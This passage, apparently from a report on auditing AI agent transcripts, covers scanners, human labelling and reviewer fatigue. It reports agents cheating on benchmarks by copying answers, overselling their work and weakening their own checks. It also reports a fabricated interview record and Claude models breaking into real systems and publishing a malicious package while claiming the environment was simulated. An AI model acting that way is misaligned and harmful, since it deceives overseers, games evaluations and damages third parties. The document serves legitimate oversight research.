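To measure how much effort this saves, the team had the software rank the actions for review in Commit0 and two other collections with known cheating. A reviewer following the ranking would reach the first clear case at the 1st, 4th and 3rd action on average, compared with the 6th, 91st and 29th in random order. These figures measure how quickly a reviewer finds one example of a problem, but not how many different problems the method misses.

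Cheating that is equally common in every group produces no red area. If all the models had copied from the history equally often, comparing them with each other would not have revealed the copying, although comparing these runs with the same models' runs on another test might have. The map also shows only what agents did, so it has no point for the missing confirmation in the refund run. A rubric can include a direct question about an omission like this.

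The two approaches work well in sequence. When Zhong and colleagues added descriptions of the behaviour they had discovered to weaker scanners' instructions, the chance that a scanner ranked a bad run above a clean one rose by up to 6.5 percentage points.

### Faults spread over several transcripts

Suppose the shop allows one goodwill credit per customer per year. A customer contacts the agent four times in one year, describes a different annoyance each time, and receives $20 each time. If the agent cannot see earlier credits, each transcript shows a polite agent following the policy. Judged one run at a time, the violation rate is zero, and a person reading any single transcript will find no fault either. The violation is visible only when someone compares the four runs.

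Kapoor and colleagues discovered a leak with the same structure. The official scaffold for τ-bench's airline tasks included a file of worked examples for the agent. In a single transcript these look like ordinary instructions, but they invalidate the score because they are also tasks in the test. The team noticed this through transcript analysis after spending about $1,000 on the runs, and removed the scaffold from its results. The agents that booked with the wrong card and over the budget were also using this scaffold, so they made those errors despite having seen examples from the test.

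If the team knows what connects the runs, a simple rule is enough. For example, the shop can add up the credits for each customer number. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, deals with cases where nobody knows the connection in advance. In its main example, two requests are scattered among hundreds of ordinary ones. One is for a script that encrypts files and saves the key, and the other is for a web page telling the reader to pay to get the files back. The script and the page could each have an innocent purpose, but together they make ransomware.

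Their system, Meerkat, first puts similar transcripts into groups, and similar groups into larger ones, so that related requests end up near each other. It then gives an agent the transcripts, the grouping, and a rule in plain language, such as that nobody may combine the model's answers to do harm. The agent looks through the groups, compares suspicious transcripts, and examines some groups more closely. It returns an overall verdict, the sets of transcripts it judges to break the rule together, and a score for each transcript.

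Stein and colleagues tested Meerkat on collections of about 600 transcripts, six of which belonged to one harmful project. They measured average precision, which is higher when the harmful transcripts are nearer the top of the ranking. A random order would score about 0.01. For biology projects, a scanner that judged each transcript separately scored close to 0. Meerkat scored 0.142, which is clearly better, but most of the transcripts high on its list are still harmless. Meerkat did worse in these large collections than in smaller ones.

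Meerkat's results also vary between searches. On one of the hardest collections, it ranked the harmful transcripts better than chance in one of ten searches with little reasoning, and in five of ten with the most reasoning, which used about 13 times as many tokens. A single search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a large collection contains no harmful transcripts.

Stein and colleagues also used Meerkat on real evaluations and checked its findings by hand. In March 2026, a scaffold called ForgeCode led the public ranking of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a command line, with a pass rate of 81.8 percent. Meerkat searched 364 ForgeCode transcripts and found that the scaffold had given the agent instruction files, which on two tasks clearly contained the exact answer. One of these files described how an earlier run had failed by writing the wrong name,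 and gave the expected one. The agent copied that name, then checked its answer against the same file.

To estimate the effect on the score, the team replaced the result of every run that mentioned the file with the result from the next-best submission using the same model. The pass rate fell to 71.7 percent, and the submission dropped from first to 14th place. This estimate is rough because the agent might have solved some of those tasks without the file, and the file may not have contained an answer in every run that mentioned it.

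On Cybench, Meerkat found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4 percent, across 13 tasks and four models. Stein and colleagues say this is about four times earlier estimates. It is also eleven times CAISI's 0.3 percent, but CAISI's figure is a share of all runs, including failed ones. If a third of the runs had succeeded, 3.4 percent of the successes would be about 1.1 percent of all runs. The two audits may also have differed in their models and rules, so the higher figure doesn't prove that CAISI's scanners missed most of the cheating.

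A careful reader could have recognised the ForgeCode answers, and probably much of the cheating on Cybench, from a single transcript. In those cases, Meerkat helped by finding the right transcripts to read. The evidence that it can connect transcripts that look harmless on their own comes mainly from the artificial collections.

### Checking a scanner against human labels

To find out how often a scanner is right, people have to label some of the same transcripts. They should not see the scanner's output or know what result the researcher expects, since either could influence their labels. Dubois and colleagues add that researchers who check their own scanners should read the transcripts in random order. One careful person may be enough for a factual question, such as whether a tool call succeeded. Questions of tone or harm need several labelers, because people will often disagree about them.

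Kirgis and colleagues recommend testing the final rubric on held-out transcripts, which nobody used to write or improve the rubric. The set should contain flagged and unflagged runs. Kapoor and colleagues checked only flagged runs, because it is much harder to confirm that a long transcript contains no fault, so they did not measure GPT-5's recall. Precision was 87 percent for one rubric (49 runs), 94 percent for another (36 runs), and 100 percent for a third (31 runs).

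When a behaviour is rare, reviewers have to read many transcripts to find the cases a scanner missed, as the sampling of unflagged runs shows. Dubois and colleagues suggest first running a broader scanner and labelling what it finds. If the question is whether the agent looked up the answer, for instance, the broader scanner could flag all internet use. They also mention artificial examples. A team could insert 50 skipped confirmations into otherwise normal transcripts and count how many the scanner flags. This measures recall for the kinds of fault the team thought of, and recall may be lower for other kinds.

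Which mistakes matter most depends on the scanner's purpose. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that deletes a database. This is rare and easy to confirm, so the scanner should miss as few cases as possible, even if it raises more false alarms. Someone estimating how a behaviour affects success has to consider both missed cases and false alarms, because either can bias the result.

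A scanner's precision can be far higher on a validation set than in actual use. Suppose a scanner flags 90 percent of bad runs and 3 percent of clean ones. The next table shows its results on a set with equal numbers of bad and clean runs, and on 10,000 runs of which 0.3 percent are bad.

| | Bad runs | Clean runs | Bad runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set | 200 | 200 | 180 | 6 | 97% |
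| All runs | 30 | 9,970 | 27 | 299 | 8% |

The two rows differ only in prevalence, not in the scanner. Kapoor and colleagues measured a precision of 87 percent for instruction violations on AssistantBench. GPT-5 flagged these violations in about half of the successful runs and two thirds of the failed ones, so we can't infer from that figure how precise a scanner would be for something that happens once in 300 runs.

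A precision of 8 percent can still be useful. A reviewer has to open about 12 flagged transcripts to find one bad run, compared with about 333 transcripts drawn at random. To make half the flags correct, the team would have to reduce the false alarm rate from 3 percent to 0.27 percent. By the rule of three, confirming such a low rate would take about 1,100 clean runs without a false alarm.

### Estimating prevalence from the flags

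The share of flagged runs is a poor estimate of prevalence, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed cases. A team that knows how often the scanner makes each mistake can correct for both. Specificity is the share of clean runs that the scanner leaves unflagged, so a scanner that wrongly flags 3 percent of them has a specificity of 97 percent. The flagged runs consist of the bad runs it catches and the clean runs it flags by mistake:

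flag rate = recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

If the scanner with 90 percent recall flags 5 percent of all runs, the estimated prevalence is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), or 0.02 ÷ 0.87, which is 2.3 percent. In 10,000 runs, that means 230 bad ones. The scanner would flag 207 of them and 293 clean runs, for a total of 500 flags.

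Small errors in the specificity change the prevalence estimate a lot. If the specificity is 96 percent instead of 97, the estimate falls to 1.2 percent, and if it is 98, the estimate rises to 3.4 percent. If the team estimated the specificity from 100 clean runs and the scanner wrongly flagged three of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for the false alarm rate runs from about 0.6 to 8.5 percent. The prevalence could then be anywhere from 0 to 4.9 percent, even if the recall is exactly right. With 30 false alarms in 1,000 clean runs, the range for the prevalence narrows to roughly 0.9 to 3.4 percent.

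A flag rate below the false alarm rate makes the estimate negative. This may be due to chance, or the scanner may raise fewer false alarms on these runs than on those in the validation set. Recall and specificity can also differ between models, for example because they word refusals differently. A team comparing two agents should therefore measure recall and specificity for each. Otherwise, an apparent difference in behaviour may only reflect how well the scanner recognises that behaviour in each agent.

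### Whether scanners only move the problem up a level

Kirgis and colleagues discuss the objection that scanning recreates the problem it is meant to solve. A team that doesn't trust a score may have a language model read the transcripts, but then it has to evaluate that model, perhaps with another model, and so on. Repeatedly scanning million-token transcripts is also expensive, and the same money could pay for more runs or more tasks.

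They reply that scanning doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, and that reading for one specific behaviour is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model that is an unreliable agent can still be a good grader. They argue that scanning costs less than running the agent because a scanner processes the full transcript only a few times, whereas an agent processes its growing record at every step. They also think that reading a small number of transcripts closely is worth more than additional runs.

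The reply is convincing when the team knows what it is looking for, but less so for unknown behaviour, where Claude Opus 4.6 could read the history command and still miss the problem. The chain of evaluations also has to end somewhere, in practice with people who label a sample. Those labels can also be wrong. The Princeton and Amazon teams disagreed on 9 of 50 tasks, and a scanner's measured accuracy cannot be more trustworthy than the labels used to measure it. But a few hundred human labels can test a scanner that then reads 10,000 transcripts, which is a better use of the labellers' time than reading a few hundred transcripts and ignoring the rest.

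Even if every individual label is reasonable, an analyst's choices can together produce a finding that nobody else can reproduce. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) warn in *Transect* that analysts are free to choose the scanning model, the rubric, the statistics, and whether to judge single tool calls, reasoning or longer sequences, and each choice may be defensible. They describe the danger as "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims". Someone who tries five rubrics and reports only the most striking result has learned little about the agent.

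Their software, Transect, stores the rubric, the scanning models and their individual answers, and links each label to the messages it is based on. It also helps users test whether the labels change when the categories are renamed but their definitions stay the same. Pilditch and colleagues stress that agreement between scanning models does not make a label correct, and that checking whether it is correct usually takes an expert's judgement.

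The choice of what to scan can matter as much as the rubric. In one example, a research agent delegated work to 79 subordinate agents, which produced 89 percent of the run's nearly 13 million tokens. A scanner that read only the main agent's messages would have missed most of the work. Transect's built-in scanner for subordinate agents labels them by the instructions they received, which may differ from what they did, so a reviewer who needs to know what they did has to read their transcripts too.

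## Keeping human reviewers accurate: fatigue, rare faults and long transcripts

Samples and scanners reduce the number of transcripts a team has to read, but a person must still judge the rest. A 10,000-word transcript takes about 40 minutes to read, and few people can read closely all day. One person reading for four hours a day would finish six such transcripts daily, and at that rate would need more than four years to read the UK AI Security Institute's 6,390 cybersecurity runs.

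Judging a transcript takes longer than reading it. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had four people with experience in software engineering and debugging mark every error in 148 agent runs. Marking took about 30 minutes per run for web research and 40 for software repair, and several rounds of checking raised the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes. *MAADBench* (2026) estimates the cost at roughly $38 per transcript if annotators earn $20 an hour. The 120 readings in the shop's plan would take 80 hours at reading speed, and about 230 hours if each transcript were marked and checked this way.

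Finding the cause of a failure is hard even for experts. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked three experts to examine 184 failures of multi-agent systems and name the earliest mistake in each whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The experts spent 84.3 hours, or 27.5 minutes per failure, and marked between 15 and 30 percent of their verdicts as uncertain. When an agent had failed to find something online, they had to visit the websites themselves to learn whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

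### How often readers agree

People who label the same transcripts often disagree, as the two teams did on nine of the 50 airline tasks. Researchers usually report agreement as kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people independently classified 536 failures of multi-agent systems. Their kappa for the exact set of categories was 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They agreed more closely on where the failure occurred, with all three choosing the same point in 73.9 percent of cases and at least two in 95.9 percent. One category had a kappa of only 0.37. It made up 86 of the 123 labels that the team added in its final version, so the readers had probably overlooked it more often than they had disputed it.

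In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged whether agents had a basis for what they told each other, and agreed with a kappa of only 0.40. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, hired people to judge 106 runs in which an agent used a web browser, with at least two people per run. Kappa was 0.53 to 0.57 for whether the agent had achieved the user's goal, and 0.36 to 0.45 for how well it had carried out the task. The reviewers agreed less about the agent's steps, which are the main reason to read a transcript.

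A high percentage of agreement can hide poor agreement about rare faults. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), two experts agreed on 88 percent of 343 labels, but kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, was 0.23. If the labels were a simple yes or no, these figures would fit two readers who each said yes about 29 times but had only about nine of those cases in common. Most of their agreement would then be on cases where both said no.

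The same caution applies to TRAIL. Reviewers checked the labels on 1,141 recorded steps and changed about 5.4 percent of them, which Deshpande and colleagues take as a sign of high agreement. But only about 29 percent of the steps in the collection contain an error. If most of the changes were to those steps, the reviewers revised almost one in five of their labels. The reviewers also started from someone else's labels, like the second researcher in the shopping study.

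Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, later found inconsistencies in the TRAIL labels. They work for Deepchecks, which makes evaluation software, and were testing their own system on these labels, but their examples are easy to check. In one run, an agent kept calling a page-scrolling tool with invalid values. The annotators placed this error on the tool call in steps 4 and 5, but on the model's message in steps 6 and 7. Elsewhere, the annotators gave one mistake two labels with overlapping definitions, "Goal Deviation" and "Instruction Non-compliance". A clearer rubric could have prevented both problems, but more rest wouldn't have.

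Experts can also label runs by a standard that others reject. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) contains more than 1,300 web-agent runs labelled by experts, with 89.3 percent agreement between the experts. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 of the runs labelled as successes and judged that eight had failed. They applied their own guidelines, so some of the eight may reflect a different definition of success rather than something the experts missed.

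### Attention during a long session

During the Second World War, radar operators seemed to miss more signals the longer they were on watch. Norman Mackworth tested this in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). People watched a pointer that moved one step every second and had to respond when it occasionally jumped two steps. They missed about 15 percent of these jumps in the first half hour and more than 25 percent in each of the next three half hours. *Meta-Analysis of the Sensitivity Decrement in Vigilance* (1995), by See, Howe and colleagues, found that the size of such declines depends a great deal on the task.

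Reading a transcript differs from watching for the double jump, which was over in a second, because a reader can slow down, go back or take a break. Reading mammograms is a closer comparison, since specialists do it at their own pace. *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer* (Taylor-Phillips et al., 2024) analysed the work of 360 specialists who had examined mammograms from more than a million women. As a session went on, the specialists became faster and raised fewer false alarms, and they did not become significantly worse at finding cancer.

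Mackworth's results are therefore weak evidence that transcript readers get worse after half an hour. But a specialist reads many mammograms in the time it takes to read one long transcript, and following an argument for 40 minutes may be tiring in other ways. A team can check its own readers by giving them transcripts in random order and comparing how many faults they report early and late in their sessions.

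Short sessions are easy to arrange, and Mackworth found that the decline disappeared when people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) also tried to counter fatigue, in breast screening, where two specialists usually read each mammogram. They had the second specialist read the batch in reverse order, hoping that the two would be tired at different points. In a trial with about 1.2 million women, this made no significant difference to the number of cancers found.

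### Why readers miss rare faults

Readers are more likely to miss faults when faults are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools on screens cluttered with other objects. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the screens contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. They missed more when tools were rare partly because they gave up sooner on each screen.

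Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, almost eliminated the tendency to miss rare targets more often by letting people correct their previous answer. Some of the misses had apparently been hasty key presses, which would matter little to someone writing notes on a transcript. But the effect also appears among professionals who work at their own pace. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a clinic's ordinary work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When some of them read the same cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12 percent. They knew the second session was a test, which may explain part of the improvement.

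Cancer occurs in well under 1 percent of screening mammograms, about as rarely as CAISI's agents looked up answers on Cybench. A reader who has to reach the end of a transcript can't stop searching early, but can start to skim. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found that people miss rare targets mainly because they demand more evidence before reporting one. After 200 honest runs, a reader who sees an agent open the project's history will probably be quicker to assume an innocent reason.

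### Deferring to an automated verdict

People tend to follow a computer's verdict even when it is wrong and they could have found the mistake themselves. This is called automation bias. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists classify mammograms next to a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80 percent of the mammograms when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did so for 82 and 46 percent.

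This finding should apply to transcript review better than the one about declining attention, because the radiologists had much the same task as a person reviewing a transcript scanner's flags. They had the full evidence and a verdict that was usually right.

Automated tests can have a similar effect. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that the automated checks caught, and sometimes had one that passed them. Participants readily noticed the defects that the checks caught but often missed those that passed, while remaining confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted what they saw. Defects that pass the checks may be harder to find anyway, so the passing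 result did not necessarily mislead participants.

In earlier interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, several of the 12 regular AI users said they check less once an AI system has done well a few times. One became careful again only after the system cited an article that did not exist.

Some evidence also comes from agent transcripts. Rosset and colleagues showed their annotators an automated verifier's verdict and reasoning after the annotators had judged the 106 web runs. The annotators then changed 16.6 percent of their judgements about whether the agent had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. Their agreement with the verifier, measured by kappa, rose from 0.39 to 0.63.

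Rosset and colleagues think that the verifier pointed out failures the annotators had missed. That is plausible, since the verifier could cite screenshots from anywhere in the run. But agreement would also have risen if the annotators had given in to a confidently worded explanation. The researchers could have distinguished the two by showing deliberately wrong verdicts on some runs and counting how often annotators accepted them.

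### Summaries and better displays

Nobody appears to have done the most direct experiment, which would randomly assign some reviewers to statistics and others to transcripts and compare the faults they find. Small experiments have tested ways to present a single agent run.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, using a web-browsing agent called Magentic-UI. In the first, participants had the usual record of the agent's steps, with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent had guessed the child's price, and only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed the record's claim that the agent had put three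 items in a shopping cart, although the browser showed two.

The second study compared three kinds of summary, each linked to screenshots of the evidence. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and the second was a short text with clickable citations. The third listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements of the task, with a tick beside each requirement it had met.

| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
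|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each kind of summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the differences. The participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. Others said they could see supporting evidence for everything they had thought to check. A link to a passage proves that the passage exists, but the reader still has to consider what the agent did not look at. Participants liked the list of assumptions because it showed some of these gaps, and one praised it for showing what the agent had been unable to find.

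In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined these lessons in a new display. Participants found errors about two thirds of a standard deviation faster, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the wrong answer than people using the old display. This is a serious drawback for a team that relies on reviewers to say when they are unsure.

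In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) got better results on an easier task. They built a display that separates an agent's reasoning, tool calls and files, and shows how long each activity took. Eight people answered questions such as which files the agent had produced. With the new display they took 90 seconds per question and were 93 percent accurate, compared with 145 seconds and 80 percent with an existing display. One very low score on the existing display accounts for part of the difference in accuracy. The participants also knew what to look for, unlike a reviewer searching for an unknown fault.

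Reviewers can also judge a long run one step at a time. *Annotrace* (2026), a tool that attaches questions to each step, describes a run that reached the correct final answer but included eight wasted rounds of searching and a check that the agent's own reasoning contradicted. A reader who gives a single verdict on the whole run could easily leave these problems out.

A test of automated review supports this approach. When Madvil and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 whole web-research transcripts, 29 percent of the steps it marked as faulty matched the human labels, compared with 82 percent when their system judged steps separately with some surrounding context. Nobody has shown a similar gain for people, who would still have to keep the whole run in mind to notice an omission such as the missing confirmation.

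### Blind reading, planted cases and second readers

To avoid automation bias, reviewers can record their own verdict before they see the scanner's, as Rosset and colleagues' annotators did. Their verdicts then show what people find unaided, and they can still use the scanner's verdict to catch what they missed. Annotrace can have a model answer the human annotator's questions in advance. This may save time, but if annotators see the model's answers first, their own answers no longer show what they would have found unaided.

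Blind reading also protects estimates based on stratified samples from reviewers' expectations. A reviewer who reads 100 flagged runs and then 300 unflagged ones will expect faults only in the first group, and may judge the flagged runs more strictly. Shuffling the 400 transcripts and removing the flags prevents this.

To measure how much readers miss, a team can plant transcripts with known faults among the others. Airports test baggage screeners in the same way, by sometimes inserting the image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag. If a reader finds 28 of 40 planted faults, the estimated recall is 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 53 to 83 percent. If the same reader finds faults in 2 percent of the real transcripts and raises no false alarms, the corrected fault rate is 0.02 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.9 percent. The uncertainty in recall gives a range of about 2.4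 to 3.8 percent, before allowing for sampling error in the real transcripts.

The planted faults have to be about as hard to notice as real ones, and the team must leave them out of its fault counts. They also make faults more common, which should help readers stay alert. If the team later stops planting them, readers' recall may fall below the measured figure.

Planting cases may not be enough if readers aren't told whether they caught them. In 2007 experiments, Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to make people more willing to report rare targets. Most failed, but a short practice period worked when it had many targets and people learned after each answer whether it was right. The benefit lasted into the next period of rare targets. A review team could imitate this by starting each session with a few short excerpts, half of them faulty, and discussing the answers. The effect of such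 practice on transcript reading is untested.

A second person who reads a share of the transcripts can catch some of what the first one missed. For *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), a second annotator with 14 years of experience in computer science practised on separate cases, then labelled 150 failures and 50 steps without a failure. The annotator did not see the earlier labels or any labels from a language model. Including steps without a failure allowed the annotator to find missed faults as well as false alarms.

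Two independent readings also give an estimate of what both readers missed. If the first reader finds a faults, the second finds b, and they have c in common, the estimated total is

a × b ÷ c

Suppose two people read the same 300 transcripts. One finds 12 faulty runs, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. Together they have found 14, and the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. This calculation assumes that a fault one reader misses is no harder than average for the other to find. Both readers tend to miss subtle faults, so the true total is probably higher. The estimate would be useless if the readers discussed cases before both had finished.

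### Dashboards with too many alerts

Reviewers of statistics can also stop paying attention. Suppose the shop's dashboard tracks 40 measures, such as refund rates and tool errors, and raises an alert whenever a measure leaves the range it stays within on 95 percent of normal days. Even if nothing is wrong, the dashboard will raise two alerts a day on average. If the measures vary independently, only 13 percent of days will pass without an alert. Staff will soon learn that most alerts are false alarms.

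Hospitals have long dealt with this problem, known as alert fatigue. In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to automated reminders. The clinicians became about 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one during a visit, and repeated reminders lowered acceptance further. Their response to a newly introduced alert did not decline over time, so the number and repetition of alerts seem to matter more than familiarity.

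The shop could widen the normal range to three standard deviations on either side of the average, which would cover 99.73 percent of days. False alerts would then occur about once every nine days, but the dashboard would take longer to detect a small rise in wrong refunds. Combining repeated alerts reduces the number of alerts without delaying detection. If the UK AI Security Institute had received an alert for every transcript in which model B4 used its stock refusal, it would have had more than 200. A single alert with the count and links to a few randomly chosen transcripts would have been easier to act on.

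## Reviewing agents in everyday use

When the shop puts its agent to work, nobody specifies in advance what the database should contain at the end of each conversation, so no program can grade the result. The shop's test produced 500 transcripts, but with 10,000 conversations a week, everyday use produces that many in about eight hours. The customers' transcripts contain real names, addresses and purchases, which limits who may read them. A fault found in testing lowers the agent's score, but by the time someone finds the same fault in everyday use, the agent may already have sent a customer's money to the wrong card.

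### Ratings and completion rates in place of a grade

The shop still tracks how many people use the agent, how many conversations reach an end, and how customers rate it in stars. Each of these numbers can improve while the agent gets worse. Customers write again when their problem isn't solved, which raises the usage count. If the software counts a conversation as complete when the customer stops writing, it also counts conversations in which the customer gave up.

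Ratings reflect only what the customer can see. The woman with the leaking kettle thanked the agent and would probably have given it five stars, because she had not read the policy that required a confirmation. Other customers may give five stars for a refund the policy forbids and one star for a correct refusal.

Ratings also depend on which customers leave them. Suppose 500 of 10,000 conversations annoy the customer, and that 20 percent of annoyed customers and 4 percent of the others leave a rating. The shop receives 100 bad ratings and 380 good ones, so 21 percent of ratings are bad, although only 5 percent of conversations went badly. If a more prominent rating button then doubles the response rate of the other customers to 8 percent, the share of bad ratings falls to 12 percent, even though the agent hasn't changed.

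Later events give better evidence of whether the agent did its job well. The shop can check whether a customer came back with the same problem, and a software company can check whether its programmers had to undo the agent's change. But this information arrives late, and it doesn't reveal faults that nobody notices.

### Two faults in 8,600 coding sessions

In 2026, researchers measured misbehaviour in real use by having a language model judge 8,600 coding sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from their own work with coding agents. After reading individual sessions, the researchers chose two behaviours to count. One was overselling, in which the agent leads the user to believe that its work is more complete or better tested than the transcript supports. In the other, the agent weakens the checks on its own work without the user's permission.

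For each behaviour, Claude Fable drafted a rubric from a short description and some annotated transcripts, and the researchers rewrote it by hand where necessary. They applied the rubric to 100 randomly drawn runs, read some of the cases marked as severe, compared other verdicts with a small set of human labels, and revised the wording. After several rounds, they added a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to challenge every severe finding by writing the strongest argument that the behaviour was absent and then deciding whether the finding should stand. The researchers read the cases on which the two models disagreed and revised the rubric again. Claude Opus 5 was the main judge.

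A case counted as severe if it had serious consequences, such as untested code going live, or if the misconduct was blatant. In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a planned program and record the answers for other agents to follow. The interview tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent treated each one as a specific choice by the user, wrote the choices into a file of decisions, and presented a summary. The interview would have counted as finished in a completion rate, but the user then asked where the answers had come from.

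The rubric also included a borderline case. An agent added a link to a web page that only logged-in users could see, and it listed the link under "Verified working" without having seen the page. The researchers counted this as overselling, but not as severe overselling, because the agent had good reason to expect the link to be there and the user could check at a glance.

In the public collection, 1.8 percent of sessions contained severe overselling and 1.9 percent contained a severe weakening of review. Both figures are probably too low, because the second model examined only severe findings, so it could remove cases but not add them, and the judge had to treat anything uncertain as not severe. The researchers also found it hard to catch agents that misled by omission, because proving that an agent never did something requires checking the whole transcript. For similar reasons, they decided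 not to measure laziness.

The 1.9 percent also depends heavily on whose sessions were collected. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases, possibly because that user's instructions contained detailed review rules. An agent can only weaken a review that someone has asked for, so a company with strict rules could see a higher rate than one with none, even if both use the same agent. Dividing the cases by the number of sessions in which some check applied would give a more informative rate.

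The researchers warn against using their results to compare models. Users choose different models for different work, and each model's sessions were a different, non-random part of the data. A fair comparison would require giving each model the same tasks.

Even with the full transcript, the researchers could not always judge how much harm an agent had done. They did not have all the code, so they often couldn't tell how much a skipped test mattered. Sometimes their only evidence was the user's reaction. Some users left early, and some withdrew their own complaints. Others saw the agent bypass a check and gave it more work, which may have meant they didn't mind.

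A rate of about 2 percent produces many cases when use is heavy. A company with 10,000 coding sessions a day would have about 180 with severe overselling. Reading only those, at 40 minutes each, would take 120 hours, which is a day's work for 30 people who can each read closely for four hours a day. A single programmer with 80 sessions a month would have a 77 percent chance of at least one case that month, if the cases are independent.

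Developers sometimes publish much lower rates, but may be counting something else. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in less than 0.01 percent of completions. A completion is one response by the model, and an agent's run can contain dozens. If each of 50 responses in a run has a 0.01 percent chance of containing the behaviour, about 0.5 percent of such runs will contain it. The published figure also leaves out whatever the monitoring missed.

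### Break-ins that surfaced months later

Anthropic's searches of stored transcripts in 2026 show how long serious misconduct can go unnoticed. The cases come from tests and internal work rather than customers' use, but they raise the same difficulties. The misconduct harmed outside organisations, the test scores did not measure this harm, and there were far too many transcripts for people to read.

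On July 21, OpenAI disclosed an incident involving its own models. Anthropic began a search two days later and reported on July 30 that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In three incidents, the earliest from April, Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Claude had been working on capture-the-flag exercises and had been told it had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

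The first search had missed some transcripts. In its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic explains that it had relied on an AI agent for the search because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to investigate, staff discovered another set of runs with internet access. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January.

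Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, the logs of subordinate agents and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 percent, which Claude reviewed. At 40 minutes per transcript, people would have needed over 3,000 years of full-time work to review them.

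| Search | What Anthropic examined | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 test runs with possible internet access | Three incidents |
| August | Runs that the July search had missed | A fourth incident, from January |
| By September | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | The same four, and none as severe |
| By October | Runs with possible or intended internet access, for milder cases | Four categories of unintended action |

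The large search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging but weak evidence that it missed nothing. A search that catches 47 percent of such incidents would still find all four about 5 percent of the time. The known incidents may also be easier to find than others, since the same partner built the exercises that all four came from.

Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, which stop customers from using Claude for attacks, would have blocked the three break-ins in the July report, but they were not running. Anthropic leaves them off in these tests because the instructions for any hacking exercise trigger them, usually before the agent has done anything. The tests needed a safeguard that could distinguish attacks on real systems from those that were part of the exercise.

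### When the agent's explanation persuades the reviewer

In the worst of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python programs and add-ons. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that the internet around it was simulated.

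Anthropic at first accepted this explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had changed its mind and regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. The new assessment relied on experiments in which researchers restarted the run at various points and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown single tool outputs without the preceding transcript, were much more likely to recognise that a system was real.

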